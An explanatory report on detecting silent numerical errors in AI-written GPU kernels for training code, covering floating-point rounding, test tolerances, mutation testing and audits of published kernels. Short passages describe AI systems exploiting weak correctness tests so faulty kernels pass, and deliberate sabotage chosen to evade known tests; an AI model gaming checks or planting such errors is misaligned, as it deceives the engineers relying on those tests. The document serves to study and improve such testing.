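# Detecting subtle numerical errors in AI-written machine-learning infrastructure code

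## What makes a numerical error in training code hard to see?

A silent error is a wrong result that a computer returns without a crash, a warning or any other signal. Machine-learning software is prone to them. Training a neural network consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications, trillions at a time, on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips. A program that gets some of them slightly wrong will often finish and produce a working model, though perhaps a worse one than correct code would have produced. AI systems now write much of this software, including the low-level programs used to train the next models.

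Numerical errors in training code are hard to see because nobody knows what the numbers inside a half-trained model should be, and two correct programs seldom agree to the last digit. Both difficulties follow from how training works and how computers store numbers. Most software can be checked against some outside standard, as when a payslip is compared with the contract to test a payroll program.

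### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training takes many thousands of steps, each of which adjusts the weights so that the model predicts its training text a little better. In one small run, described in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) trained a 12-layer version of the model GPT-2 on four Nvidia GPUs, using 524,288 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step.

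The step begins with the forward pass, in which each GPU runs its share of the text through the layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly.

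The four GPUs now exchange and average their gradients, so they all hold the same one. The program then computes the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the gradient's entries. If the norm exceeds a limit, 1.0 in this run, the program scales the whole gradient down so that its norm equals the limit. Finally, the optimizer updates the weights. Qiu and Yao used AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It moves the weight by a small factor, the learning rate, times the first average divided by the square root of the second. The next step starts from the new weights.

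One step of this very small run takes about 400 trillion operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Engineers mostly watch two numbers computed from them, the loss and the gradient norm.

Every stage of the training step runs as kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or similar chip. When a researcher writes a line in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, PyTorch selects a kernel for the operation and launches it. Chip makers supply kernels for common operations, but not for every operation. Meta, which runs Nvidia and AMD chips alongside its own, needs thousands of kernel configurations because the number grows with the product of chip types, model designs and operations.

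Programmers often make kernels faster by reorganising the arithmetic. Flash attention is a well-known example. Attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, normally produces a table of scores with one row and one column per token. Flash attention works through this table in blocks without ever storing all of it, so memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. The formula is mathematically the same, but the chip does the additions in a different order, which can change the answer.

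### Number formats and rounding

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fixed number of significant bits. More bits take more memory and time. The older standard for training is the 32-bit format fp32. The 16-bit format bf16 has the same range as fp32 but only 7 fraction bits instead of 23, and 8-bit formats (fp8) are even less precise. According to Qiu and Yao, industry commonly uses bf16 for flash attention and fp8 for the large matrix multiplications in the rest of each layer.

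| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Machine epsilon | Adding ones stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | 16,777,216 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 | 2,048 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 | 256 |
| fp8 (E4M3 variant) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 | 16 |

The last two columns follow from the gap between neighbouring numbers. Mikaitis and Woolfenden (2026), in *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation*, write a number as $x = \pm 2^e m$, with $m$ at least 1 and below 2, and give the gap at $x$, the "unit in the last place", as

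$$\mathrm{ulp}(x) = 2^{-(p-1)} \times 2^e.$$

Here $p$ is the number of significant bits, which are the fraction bits plus a leading 1 that the format does not need to store. For bf16, $p$ is 8. Machine epsilon is the gap at $x = 1$, so for bf16 it is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.0078. The gap doubles each time $x$ passes a power of two. When an exact result falls between two representable numbers, the chip normally rounds to the nearer one, and the rounding error is the difference between the rounded and exact results.

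Adding 1,000 ones in bf16, one after another, gives 256. Every total up to 256 is exact. At 256 the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers becomes $2^{-7} \times 2^8 = 2$, so the next number the format can hold is 258. The exact sum of 256 and 1 is 257, halfway between the two, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which is 256. Every later addition rounds back to 256 in the same way. An fp32 running sum gives 1,000, and rounding that total to bf16 at the end adds no error because bf16 can hold 1,000 exactly. The result depends on the accumulation precision, the format in which the kernel keeps the running sum.

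Mikaitis and Woolfenden call this effect stagnation. In a sum of positive numbers, every loss makes the total too small, so the errors accumulate, whereas random errors would partly cancel. One remedy is to use a wider format for the running sum. Others are to track each rounding error and add it back later (compensated summation), to round up or down at random with the closer value proportionally more likely, or to add numbers of similar size first.

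Weights can also stagnate. In bf16, the nearest neighbours of 1 are about 0.9961 and 1.0078. An AdamW update is typically about as large as the learning rate, which never exceeded 0.001 in Qiu and Yao's run. If a weight is exactly 1, an update of 0.001 in either direction rounds back to 1. This is why training programs usually keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, even though they do most of their computation in 16 bits.

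Working programmers do make the thousand-ones mistake. The GitHub user vacu9708 (2026) found it in four kernels in ExecuTorch, PyTorch's library for running models on phones and other small devices. The mean of 512 ones came out as 0.5. Softmax, the operation that turns scores into probabilities, gave each of 512 equal entries a probability of about 1/256, so they added up to 2. The code didn't crash, and it gives the right answer on rows of 256 or fewer equal entries. The proposed fix, *portable*, keeps the sums in fp32. PyTorch's main library typically does this already, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Summation bfloat16*.

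A running sum labeled fp32 can be less precise than fp32, because the circuits that multiply matrices may keep fewer bits internally than programmers assume. PyTorch's *Some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought* describes a kernel that imitates such hardware by cutting the last bits off its partial sums.

### Why two correct programs disagree

In floating point, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), because the chip rounds after each addition. For example, if you add a thousand ones in ten groups of 100 and then add the ten subtotals, bf16 gives exactly 1,000, because it can represent every total along the way. That is nearly four times what bf16 gives when you add the ones to a single running total, even though the inputs, format and formula are the same.

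A numerical error in training code usually has a tiny effect, and correct code can produce tiny differences too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test on eight numbers whose exact total is zero. Summing them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different answers, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero and none caused by a bug.

GPUs change the order of additions because they split a long sum among many cores, and the best split depends on the size of the job. The arithmetic can still be repeatable when the job stays the same. A program in Thinking Machines' post multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times and gets identical bits each time. But computing one row of a product alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 gave results that differed by as much as 1,669.25. Each output is the sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million,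 and the difference is less than a millionth of their combined magnitude. An engineer who saw only the 1,669 could easily mistake it for a bug.

Some kernels give different results from run to run. In an "atomic add", many cores add into the same place in memory, and the order depends on which core finishes first. The forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic adds. The backward pass of flash attention commonly does, so a training step can be harder to repeat exactly than a forward pass. One widely used version of that backward pass avoids atomic adds but does 40% more arithmetic.

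Moving a program to another chip adds further differences. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, which means getting the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different hardware. A chip can compute a × b + c with one instruction that rounds once, or with two instructions that each round, and compilers choose differently for different chips. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Different chips also draw different random numbers, even with the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that an outsider can repeat every step bit for bit. To do this, they had to impose one convention for each of these things, which reduced speed somewhat.

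Small differences also grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to a very different final model. Comparing the final weights of two runs therefore cannot show whether either run contained an error.

*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) notes that variation between runs can critically affect how well correctness tests work. A test that required identical bits would reject many good kernels, so test authors generally accept any output within a set distance of a trusted reference. Such a test also passes wrong outputs that fall within that distance.

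Code that implements the mathematics correctly can also fail because of rounding. The backward pass of flash attention needs a quantity that can be computed with either of two mathematically equal formulas. In Qiu and Yao's experiments, the usual formula, applied to values from a bf16 forward pass, made the loss suddenly explode after several thousand steps, while the alternative formula kept training stable. Since a rounding error can ruin a run and some large differences are harmless, the size of a discrepancy is a poor guide to whether it matters.

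### Where a silent error comes from

Even after an engineer has established that an output is wrong and not merely different, the cause may be a fault in the chip, an honest mistake, a test that checked too little, or a deliberate act.

Large fleets contain a small number of faulty processors that return wrong results for some computations without reporting an error. This is called silent data corruption (SDC). The fault is in the device, so the same program gives the correct answer on a healthy chip, and comparing the two results can expose the fault.

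An accidental bug is present on every machine that runs the code. ExecuTorch's old mean kernel returns 0.5 as the mean of 512 ones on a healthy chip, and a second healthy chip gives the same wrong answer. This is the main reason methods for finding bad chips do not automatically work for finding bad code.

Code can also be wrong because it was optimised against a weak test. If an AI system is rewarded for speed and a fixed test decides what counts as correct, the system can save time on anything the test doesn't check. For example, a mean kernel with a bf16 running sum is exactly right on a row of 128 ones, but returns 0.5 instead of 1 on a row of 512. A search that tries only short rows will replace the fp32 version with the bf16 one if the bf16 version runs faster. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the resulting error appears only on inputs the test omits.

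Sabotage is a silent error that a person or an AI system puts into the code on purpose. The faulty line, such as a running sum declared in bf16, may be identical to one that an honest programmer writes by mistake. Sabotage is more likely to escape testing, though, because a saboteur who knows the tests can choose an error that they all miss, while some accidental errors will happen to fall where a test catches them.

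### How much of this code AI writes

Meta's KernelEvolve is an AI system that writes kernels for the company's recommendation models. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by the team that built the system, reports that it runs continuously in production and writes kernels for hundreds of models that serve billions of people. An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and the performance goal. A language model (the paper lists Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own models) then writes a candidate kernel. The system compiles the candidate, compares its output with PyTorch's, times it, and puts the measurements into the next prompt. It may try hundreds of candidates this way.

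Each candidate's score is the running time of the PyTorch version divided by its own, or zero if it fails an accuracy check. That check is the only part of the score that tests correctness. Meta's blog post describes it as "bitwise accuracy" against a reference, while the paper describes numerical accuracy checks. The paper's wording is more plausible, because many correct kernels reorder their additions and can therefore fail a bitwise comparison. The reported results are good enough to explain the adoption. Meta reports that hours of search replace weeks of expert work, and that training throughput for one advertising model on Meta's own chips rose by more than 25%.

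A contest at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems, gives evidence from outside a large company. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, report that their University of Washington team won three awards among 245 submissions, and that no human wrote or edited any of the kernel source. They used two coding agents interchangeably, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT 5.5. They entered one track twice and took the top two places. For the first-place entry, the agent set the strategy without human direction. For the second-place entry, a person gave short directions, often a single sentence, without opening the source. These kernels run finished models rather than train them, but writing either kind takes much the same skills.

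Anthropic and Google publish figures for AI-written code of every kind, without separating out kernels or training programs. Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic also has a more relevant measure, which covers research work. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that by August Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, up from none in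 February, and that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there.

Google says its engineers review and approve what the AI generates. A careful reader who knew the thousand-ones example might well notice a running sum in the wrong number format. But such reading takes time, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026.

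## How are AI-written kernels tested, and what do the tests miss?

AI agents can write kernels faster than people can read them. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports a median length of about 7,000 lines for the kernels that one team's agents wrote for a public Nvidia benchmark. So a kernel usually counts as correct if an automatic test finds that its output matches a reference within a set tolerance. A wrong kernel passes if its errors stay within that tolerance or appear only on inputs the test doesn't include.

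### KernelBench's test

KernelBench, built by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, is a set of 250 tasks for measuring how well AI systems write kernels. Each task supplies PyTorch code for a single operation, a short chain of operations or a whole network, and the AI system has to write a faster replacement. According to the lab's introduction, *KernelBench*, a program compiles the new kernel, then runs both the PyTorch code and the kernel on five sets of random inputs, all with the same shape (the same number of rows, columns and so on). If the kernel's output matches the PyTorch code's on all five sets, the program times the kernel.

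The group stopped at five inputs to save time. It fixed the shapes because a kernel written for one shape is often faster than a general one, and the group wanted specialised kernels quickly and cheaply. The test covers only the forward pass, and usually only fp32. These limits are reasonable for a benchmark, but they matter more when the same test is used to reward a model for writing kernels during training, or to choose which kernels go into use.

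An output element $o$ matches the reference value $r$ if

$$|o - r| \le \mathrm{atol} + \mathrm{rtol} \times |r|.$$

KernelBench originally set both the absolute tolerance (atol) and the relative tolerance (rtol) to 0.01, so an output could differ from the reference value by up to 0.01 plus 1% of that value's magnitude. For a reference value of 100, the allowance is 1.01, or about 1%. For a value of 1, it is 0.02, or 2%. For a value of 0.005, it is 0.01005, about twice the value itself, so a kernel can pass by returning 0, 0.015 (three times the right answer) or −0.005 (the wrong sign). In general, returning 0 passes for any reference value with magnitude up to atol/(1 − rtol), which is about 0.0101 with these settings.

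The tolerance includes an absolute term because a purely relative test would reject correct kernels when the exact answer is close to zero, where even a harmless rounding error can be many times larger than the answer.

KernelBench has since tightened both tolerances to 0.0001 for fp32 and kept them at 0.01 for fp16 and bf16, according to *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026). *KernelAudit* compared six tests from different projects, including KernelBench's. All six used five random trials, with tolerances from 0.00001 to 0.01.

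### Why no single tolerance works

One KernelBench task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a kernel returning all zeros passes this task at a tolerance of 0.01. Zeros would pass even at 0.00001, the strictest setting among the six tests, because the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and so no output can be much larger than 0.000004.

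Benchmark builders have tried to remove such tasks. METR, an evaluation organisation, dropped every task whose outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01 (*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, 2025). Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar clean-up, which repaired tasks where possible and replaced the rest. The softmax task remained when Du and colleagues did their study.

A tolerance that is too tight rejects correct kernels. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same models' kernels at tolerances of 0.001 and 0.0001. On single-operation tasks, GPT-5.5's pass rate fell from 99% to 83% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 98% to 73%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 83%. The tasks that failed only at the stricter tolerance mostly involved long sums, where ordinary rounding error approaches 0.0001. The stricter tolerance also made GPT-5.5's kernels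 look faster on average, because it excluded slow kernels from the average.

Sometimes the reference is less accurate than the kernel being tested. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives an example from Liger-Kernel, an open-source library of training kernels. The example is the backward pass of RMSNorm, an operation that rescales each row of numbers by its root mean square. For one element, a 64-bit floating-point calculation gives 0.00146491. Liger's kernel returns 0.00146484, while the reference, PyTorch's bf16 version, returns 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. The two outputs differ by 0.00035, but PyTorch's default test for bf16 allows a difference of only about 0.00004 here, so the accurate kernel fails the test.

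An fp64 reference fixes that problem, but the right tolerance still depends on the input. The rounding error of a sum grows with the size of its terms, so if large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the error can be large relative to the total. Normalisation kernels have a related problem with rows of very small numbers, because dividing by the row's magnitude magnifies any error in the row. To match PyTorch's output, correct versions of the RMSNorm backward pass needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows of very small numbers, so a single tolerance that accepts both is 20 times wider than the ordinary inputs require.

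Developers tend to resolve the conflict by loosening the test. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that programmers had loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. One Liger test for bf16 has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. In vLLM, a library for running language models, a test of the Mamba2 kernels set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5 in most cases, so an output of zero passed wherever the correct value was between -1 and 1. Those kernels had a wrong memory offset that corrupted outputs for some combinations of sequences. The test missed this bug partly because of the loose tolerance, but also because it compared only a small part of the output and left out some of the cases that mattered. When Shi ran the faulty kernel on suitable inputs, the same tolerance was tight enough to expose the bug in 75 of 80 runs.

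### Which errors pass

Programmers can measure how good a test is by running it on code with known faults, a method called mutation testing. Du and colleagues started with correct kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks and wrote 124 rules that each make one small change, such as replacing a plus with a minus. This produced 10,303 altered kernels. Some changes had no effect, so they counted a kernel as faulty only if they found an input on which it failed and the original passed. Of the 7,384 faulty kernels, KernelBench's test missed 1,248, or 16.9%.

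| Kind of fault | Example | Faults counted | Missed by KernelBench's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | plus replaced by minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | rows and columns swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | ties broken the wrong way | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | last elements skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | a wait between threads removed | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | running sum kept in fp16 | 271 | 78.6% |

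Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelMutate*, ran a similar experiment with 1,646 seeded faults. They showed that 616 of these changed a kernel's behaviour, and a five-input test missed 77 of the 616, or 12.5%. Both studies' percentages depend on which faults the researchers chose to seed, and the 12.5% also leaves out 450 faults that remained unresolved. The differences between kinds of fault are more informative because they follow from how the test works.

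Boundary faults come from the way GPUs divide up work. A kernel processes a row in blocks of fixed size, and if the row doesn't fill the last block, the kernel has to fill the gap with values that don't change the result. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each number and divides by the total, so the right filler is minus infinity, which adds $e^{-\infty} = 0$ to the total. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested a softmax kernel that fills the gap with 0, which adds $e^0 = 1$. If a row of three zeros sits in a block of four, each output is 1/4 instead of 1/3. A row of 256 fills its blocks, so the kernel's output is correct. KernelBench's shapes also usually fit the blocks exactly, so they usually don't trigger the fault.

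A missing constant is usually easier to catch, since it changes nearly every output by a large factor. A kernel with this error can still pass if the outputs are tiny or the inputs avoid the faulty part of the formula. Leaky ReLU, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant such as 0.01. A kernel that uses 0.1 instead is correct on every positive input. KernelBench draws many of its inputs from between 0 and 1, and no number of inputs from that range will reveal the bug. Nor will they reveal that a kernel omits plain ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

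Precision faults pass mainly because the tolerance is too loose. Storing a number of ordinary size in fp16 changes it by at most about 0.05%, far less than the 1% that a relative tolerance of 0.01 allows. Du and colleagues found that KernelBench's test, at its original tolerance of 0.01, missed 169 of 183 such faults. The newer fp32 setting should catch many of them because it allows a difference of only 0.0002 for a value of 1, but it doesn't help with kernels that the benchmark tests in bf16. A low-precision running sum can also go unnoticed if the test uses only short rows.

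A chip returns NaN ("not a number") for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. A correct kernel passes the NaN on, and engineers rely on this because a NaN in the loss is a sign that something has gone wrong. But a programmer may write ReLU as the larger of $x$ and 0, and the usual GPU instruction for this returns 0 when $x$ is NaN, which hides the problem. Random test inputs contain no NaNs, so they don't expose this fault. Shah and Shrestha's *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that 868 of 2,638 kernels that had passed their tests suppress a NaN or an infinity. Some tests would miss the fault even if the input contained a NaN. The test in *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark that covers several generations of hardware, ignores every position where the reference output is NaN or infinite. It also accepts a kernel once a set fraction of the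 elements match, so a fault confined to a few elements can pass.

Kernels can also read memory they never wrote to. Its contents depend on whatever ran before and may look plausible. The start-up Wafer describes an AI-written softmax kernel that did this and passed at a tolerance of 0.001, because the correct outputs were so small that almost any small numbers would fall within the tolerance.

A race is a timing error. The threads in a block share a small memory, and a thread that needs another's result has to wait until it has been written. If the programmer leaves out the wait, the thread may read an old value. In a small test, the threads may happen to finish in the right order every time, so the error appears only under a heavier load. Running the kernel repeatedly on the same input can expose a race, but differing results don't prove there is one, because harmless atomic adds can also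 make results vary between runs.

### Testing with better inputs

Adding more inputs of the same kind exposes few additional failures. In *KernelMutate*, Li and colleagues tested 838 AI-written kernels published by three projects. Five ordinary random inputs exposed a failure in 177 kernels, and 32 exposed a failure in 179. The count rose to 289 with 32 inputs that varied the kind of numbers, and to 309 with 32 that concentrated on extreme values such as zeros and very large numbers.

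Sarkar's test varies the shapes as well. Each operation has a list of possible sizes, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025, that mixes convenient and awkward numbers. The test computes the reference in fp64 on a CPU, rounds the result to the kernel's format, and applies an absolute tolerance set for each operation and format. Sarkar tried it on 24 small kernels, 15 of them correct and 9 with seeded bugs, using 30 random cases for each kernel in both fp32 and fp16. The test caught all 9 bugs and passed all 15 correct kernels. After Sarkar added a correct and a faulty version of flash attention, the verdicts were the same on five types of GPU.

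The buggy softmax kernel shows how much the shapes matter. It failed in 13 of 30 random cases, in 6 of 10 when Sarkar used only awkward sizes, and in none of 10 with only regular sizes. The perfect overall score is weaker evidence, because Sarkar wrote the bugs by hand to imitate mistakes that language models make, some of the kernels were stand-ins that ran on an ordinary processor, and most of the bugs were large. For example, one kernel for GELU, a common operation in language models, lacks a factor of 0.5, so it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. Sarkar lists this kernel among those that pass an ordinary fixed-shape test, but a tolerance of 0.01 would reject it on any typical input. When Li and colleagues ran an adapted five-input test on the extended set with both tolerances at 0.01, it caught all ten bugs, so the set is too easy to show which of two tests is better.

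Du and colleagues used their much larger collection of faults to choose test inputs, with a program picking the inputs for each task that together exposed the most faults. Two chosen inputs per task caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's five random ones. To check for overfitting, they chose inputs using half of the faults and scored them on the other half, where two inputs still caught 94.8%. The best pair was usually one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. Ninety of the faults showed up only on ordinary inputs. If an input is mostly zeros, for instance, a kernel that reads from the wrong place often reads another zero, which hides the fault.

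They also measured the effect of *KernelBench-Verified*, an existing improvement that adds inputs scaled by 3, 0.01 and −1 and tightens the fp32 tolerance to 0.001. Together these changes raised the detection rate by 8.5 percentage points, 4.0 from the inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance. The scaled inputs keep their original shape, so they can't expose a fault at the edge of a block.

Harsher inputs can make tests reject correct kernels. In a sum of 4,096 products with mixed signs, scaling the inputs by 300 pushed a correct kernel outside KernelBench's original tolerance, because the terms grew large and mostly cancelled. Du and colleagues rebuilt a random tester from Sarkar's paper, with inputs ranging over six powers of ten, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar's own test may not share this fault, since it raised no false alarms on the correct kernels it was tried on. Li and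 colleagues' fullest set of tests rejected 7 of Sarkar's 16 correct kernels, all on numbers close to the largest that fp32 can hold.

Newer benchmarks have adopted some of these ideas. SOL-ExecBench, the Nvidia benchmark for which agents wrote the 7,000-line kernels, has 235 problems and 3,957 input shapes, and includes backward passes in bf16 and fp8. The faults in Du and colleagues' study, by contrast, were single changes to simple kernels that a language model had written for the purpose. Those kernels did not use the GPU's matrix-multiplication circuits or other techniques common in fast code, so the study's detection rates may not apply to 7,000-line kernels.

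### Calculating the tolerance

*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes setting each tolerance from measurements, at 1.5 times the error that 95% of a correct kernel's runs stay below. This rule can be too strict. In Sarkar's trial, it produced 20 new failures, mostly in operations such as softmax and layer normalisation, where a correct kernel's error is usually very small. When Shi tried the rule on library kernels, with PyTorch as the reference, it rejected between 31% and 41% of later correct runs, depending on the library. Errors measured on some inputs predicted the errors on others poorly.

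Shi's alternative is to calculate how much rounding error a correct kernel could make on the particular input. For a sum of $n$ products $x_i y_i$, with exact value $s$ and computed value $\hat{s}$, the worst case is roughly

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le n\,u \sum_i |x_i y_i|,$$

where $u$ is half of machine epsilon, or $2^{-24}$ for fp32. Rounding errors seldom all point the same way. If they behave like random errors with an average of zero, then with high probability

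$$|\hat{s} - s| \lesssim \lambda \sqrt{n}\,u \sum_i |x_i y_i|,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives a lower chance of a false alarm. For 4,096 products in fp32, the factor in front of the sum is 0.00024 in the worst case and about 0.00003 with $\lambda = 8$. Both bounds depend on the size of the terms rather than the size of the answer, so the allowance widens when large terms cancel and narrows when they don't. A fixed atol and rtol cannot do this.

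Shi's tool, numoracle, extends the calculation from single sums to whole kernels. The programmer writes a short reference program and states which format the kernel should use at each step. The tool computes the exact answer in fp64 and an error limit for every output element. It doesn't assume a particular order of additions, because a correct kernel may use any order.

The hard part of setting an error limit is handling errors that several calculations share. Suppose a kernel rounds the number $1 + 3 \times 2^{-9}$ to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds up the results. The rounding error of $2^{-9}$ enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total is off by exactly 8. A calculation that treats the 4,096 errors as independent gives a limit of 1.42 and so rejects a correct kernel. The tool tracks where each error came from and gives a limit of 17.1.

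Shi tested 13 operations from Liger-Kernel, vLLM and Unsloth (another library of training kernels), mostly with their backward passes and in three number formats. On each of two GPU types, numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels, including variants whose changes should make no difference. It caught 116 of 124 seeded faults, while four ordinary tolerance rules caught between 59 and 83. Shi also tried 400 ways of tuning fixed tolerances on Liger's kernels. Those that kept false alarms to 1% or less on every group of inputs caught at most 31 of 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50. A tolerance, chosen with full knowledge of the test runs and the faults, caught 52 but rejected 70% of correct runs on the difficult rows of small numbers.

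Shi also tested numoracle by replaying nine past changes to the three libraries. Eight of them fixed real accuracy bugs, and numoracle detected all eight bugs without rejecting the corrected code. The ninth made a kernel round its numbers the same way as another library, and the original code was not inaccurate.

Even with an exact tolerance, a test catches a fault only if its input exposes it. RMSNorm adds a tiny constant before taking a square root to avoid dividing by zero, and three of the seeded faults put this constant in the wrong place. On ordinary rows, the mistake changes the output by about one part in a million, well within normal rounding error, and numoracle missed all three faults. On rows of very small numbers, it changes the output greatly, and numoracle caught every case. One way around this problem is symbolic checking, which analyzes all inputs at once.

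Checking a kernel's outputs took 5 to 14 milliseconds, typically about 80 times as long as running the kernel. That is fast enough for a test before release but far too slow for every training step. Each new type of GPU needs a short calibration, and on some extreme inputs the tool returns neither a pass nor a fail. The programmer also has to state the number formats correctly, because the tool will accept a kernel that keeps a running sum in bf16 if the stated plan allows it. Shi's kernels were mostly established library code, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a 7,000-line kernel from an AI agent.

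### What an accepted difference does to a model

Engineers care less about a kernel's error than about its effect on the model. In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) put 1,160 published kernels into 13 finished models and ran 2,739 comparisons. In 55.28% of them, at least one of the model's outputs changed. A correct kernel can also change an output if it adds numbers in a different order, so that figure alone is not alarming. Accuracy usually moved very little, but in 11 comparisons it fell by more than 50%. The worst drop was in Google's Gemma-4-E4B, whose score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell from 67.0% to 5.5%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers.

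The researchers then added errors of a controlled size. In one model running in fp16, errors after a normalisation step changed the output for 73.6% of inputs, while errors of the same size in the final layer changed it for none. A tolerance that is safe in one part of a model can therefore be too loose in another. These experiments used trained models, where an error affects one answer at a time and does not alter the weights.

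Checking only a model's final output is a poor substitute for testing each kernel. Du and colleagues seeded faults in whole networks and compared the final outputs. This check missed 90% of the faults in the image model VGG-19 and 11% in ResNet-18. Some of these faults may be harmless, so the percentages are upper limits. Still, the gap suggests that faults in early layers are much harder to detect from the final output in some networks than in others.

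### Stricter tests on published kernels

Of the 838 published kernels in *KernelMutate*, 548 passed a five-input test with an fp32 tolerance of 0.0001. Of these, 136 (about 25%) showed a discrepancy in broader fp32 tests. Another 362 failed only when Li and colleagues ran them in fp16 or bf16. All but three of those failed to run at all, so the errors were not silent, and most of their publishers had not promised to support those formats.

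Some of the 136 discrepancies are matters of convention. One kernel adds a tiny constant, which the reference doesn't, to avoid dividing by zero, so their outputs differ on extremely small inputs. Another overwrites the negative numbers in its input, which could corrupt a later calculation but leaves the returned answer correct. Others may be false alarms on very large numbers, like the ones on Sarkar's correct kernels.

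A kernel can also pass because the test never runs it. One published program for the image model MobileNet contained a custom kernel but called only PyTorch's own operations, and it passed all 24 tests. When the researchers called the kernel directly, its output had the wrong shape.

*KernelAudit* gives a lower estimate of wrong outputs. Li and colleagues audited 716 kernels. More than half of the kernels that each of the six tests accepted failed the audit, but most of these had broken a rule against calling ready-made library routines, and their outputs could still be correct. In the two main collections of AI-written kernels, about 4% of the kernels accepted by the two tests with tolerances of 0.0001 or less had wrong outputs, compared with 8% to 10% for the four tests that used 0.01. The six tests also rejected between 5% and 12% of the kernels that passed the audit.

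The gap between 25% and 4% probably has much to do with which inputs each paper allowed. *KernelMutate* accepted any finite number as input and applied a fixed tolerance. *KernelAudit* used only inputs that each task supports, set its tolerance from the difference between fp32 and fp64 versions of the reference, and gave no verdict when that difference was too large. Its audit caught 10 of 12 kernels with planted output errors, but missed one that reused an old result and one that worked only for particular shapes.

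## How many kernels that pass their tests are wrong?

The largest audit of AI-written kernels, Shah and Shrestha's *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, reports higher figures than the 25% that Li and colleagues found in *KernelMutate* or the 4% in *KernelAudit*. It covers 2,638 kernels that Shah and Shrestha's own project had already accepted. 62.1% failed at least one of the audit's checks, and 39.5% failed a check that they would fail at any tolerance. The 39.5% comes mostly from a check on how kernels handle NaNs and infinities, and it falls to 8.7% without that check.

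### The audit of 2,638 kernels

The kernels come from Dr. Kernel, a project that released 8,920 worked examples for teaching language models to write GPU code. Each example ends in a kernel written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming, that replaces a piece of PyTorch code. Shah and Shrestha chose kernels for seven kinds of operation, including matrix multiplication, softmax and sums, and kept those for which the project had recorded a speedup. They then removed 51 that their program could not test and 281 that failed for reasons such as compiler errors.

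The release doesn't mark which kernels passed a correctness test, so a recorded speedup is only indirect evidence that a kernel was accepted. But 93.7% of the 2,638 kernels passed when the authors ran their own copy of KernelBench's original test, so most would count as correct by the field's usual standard.

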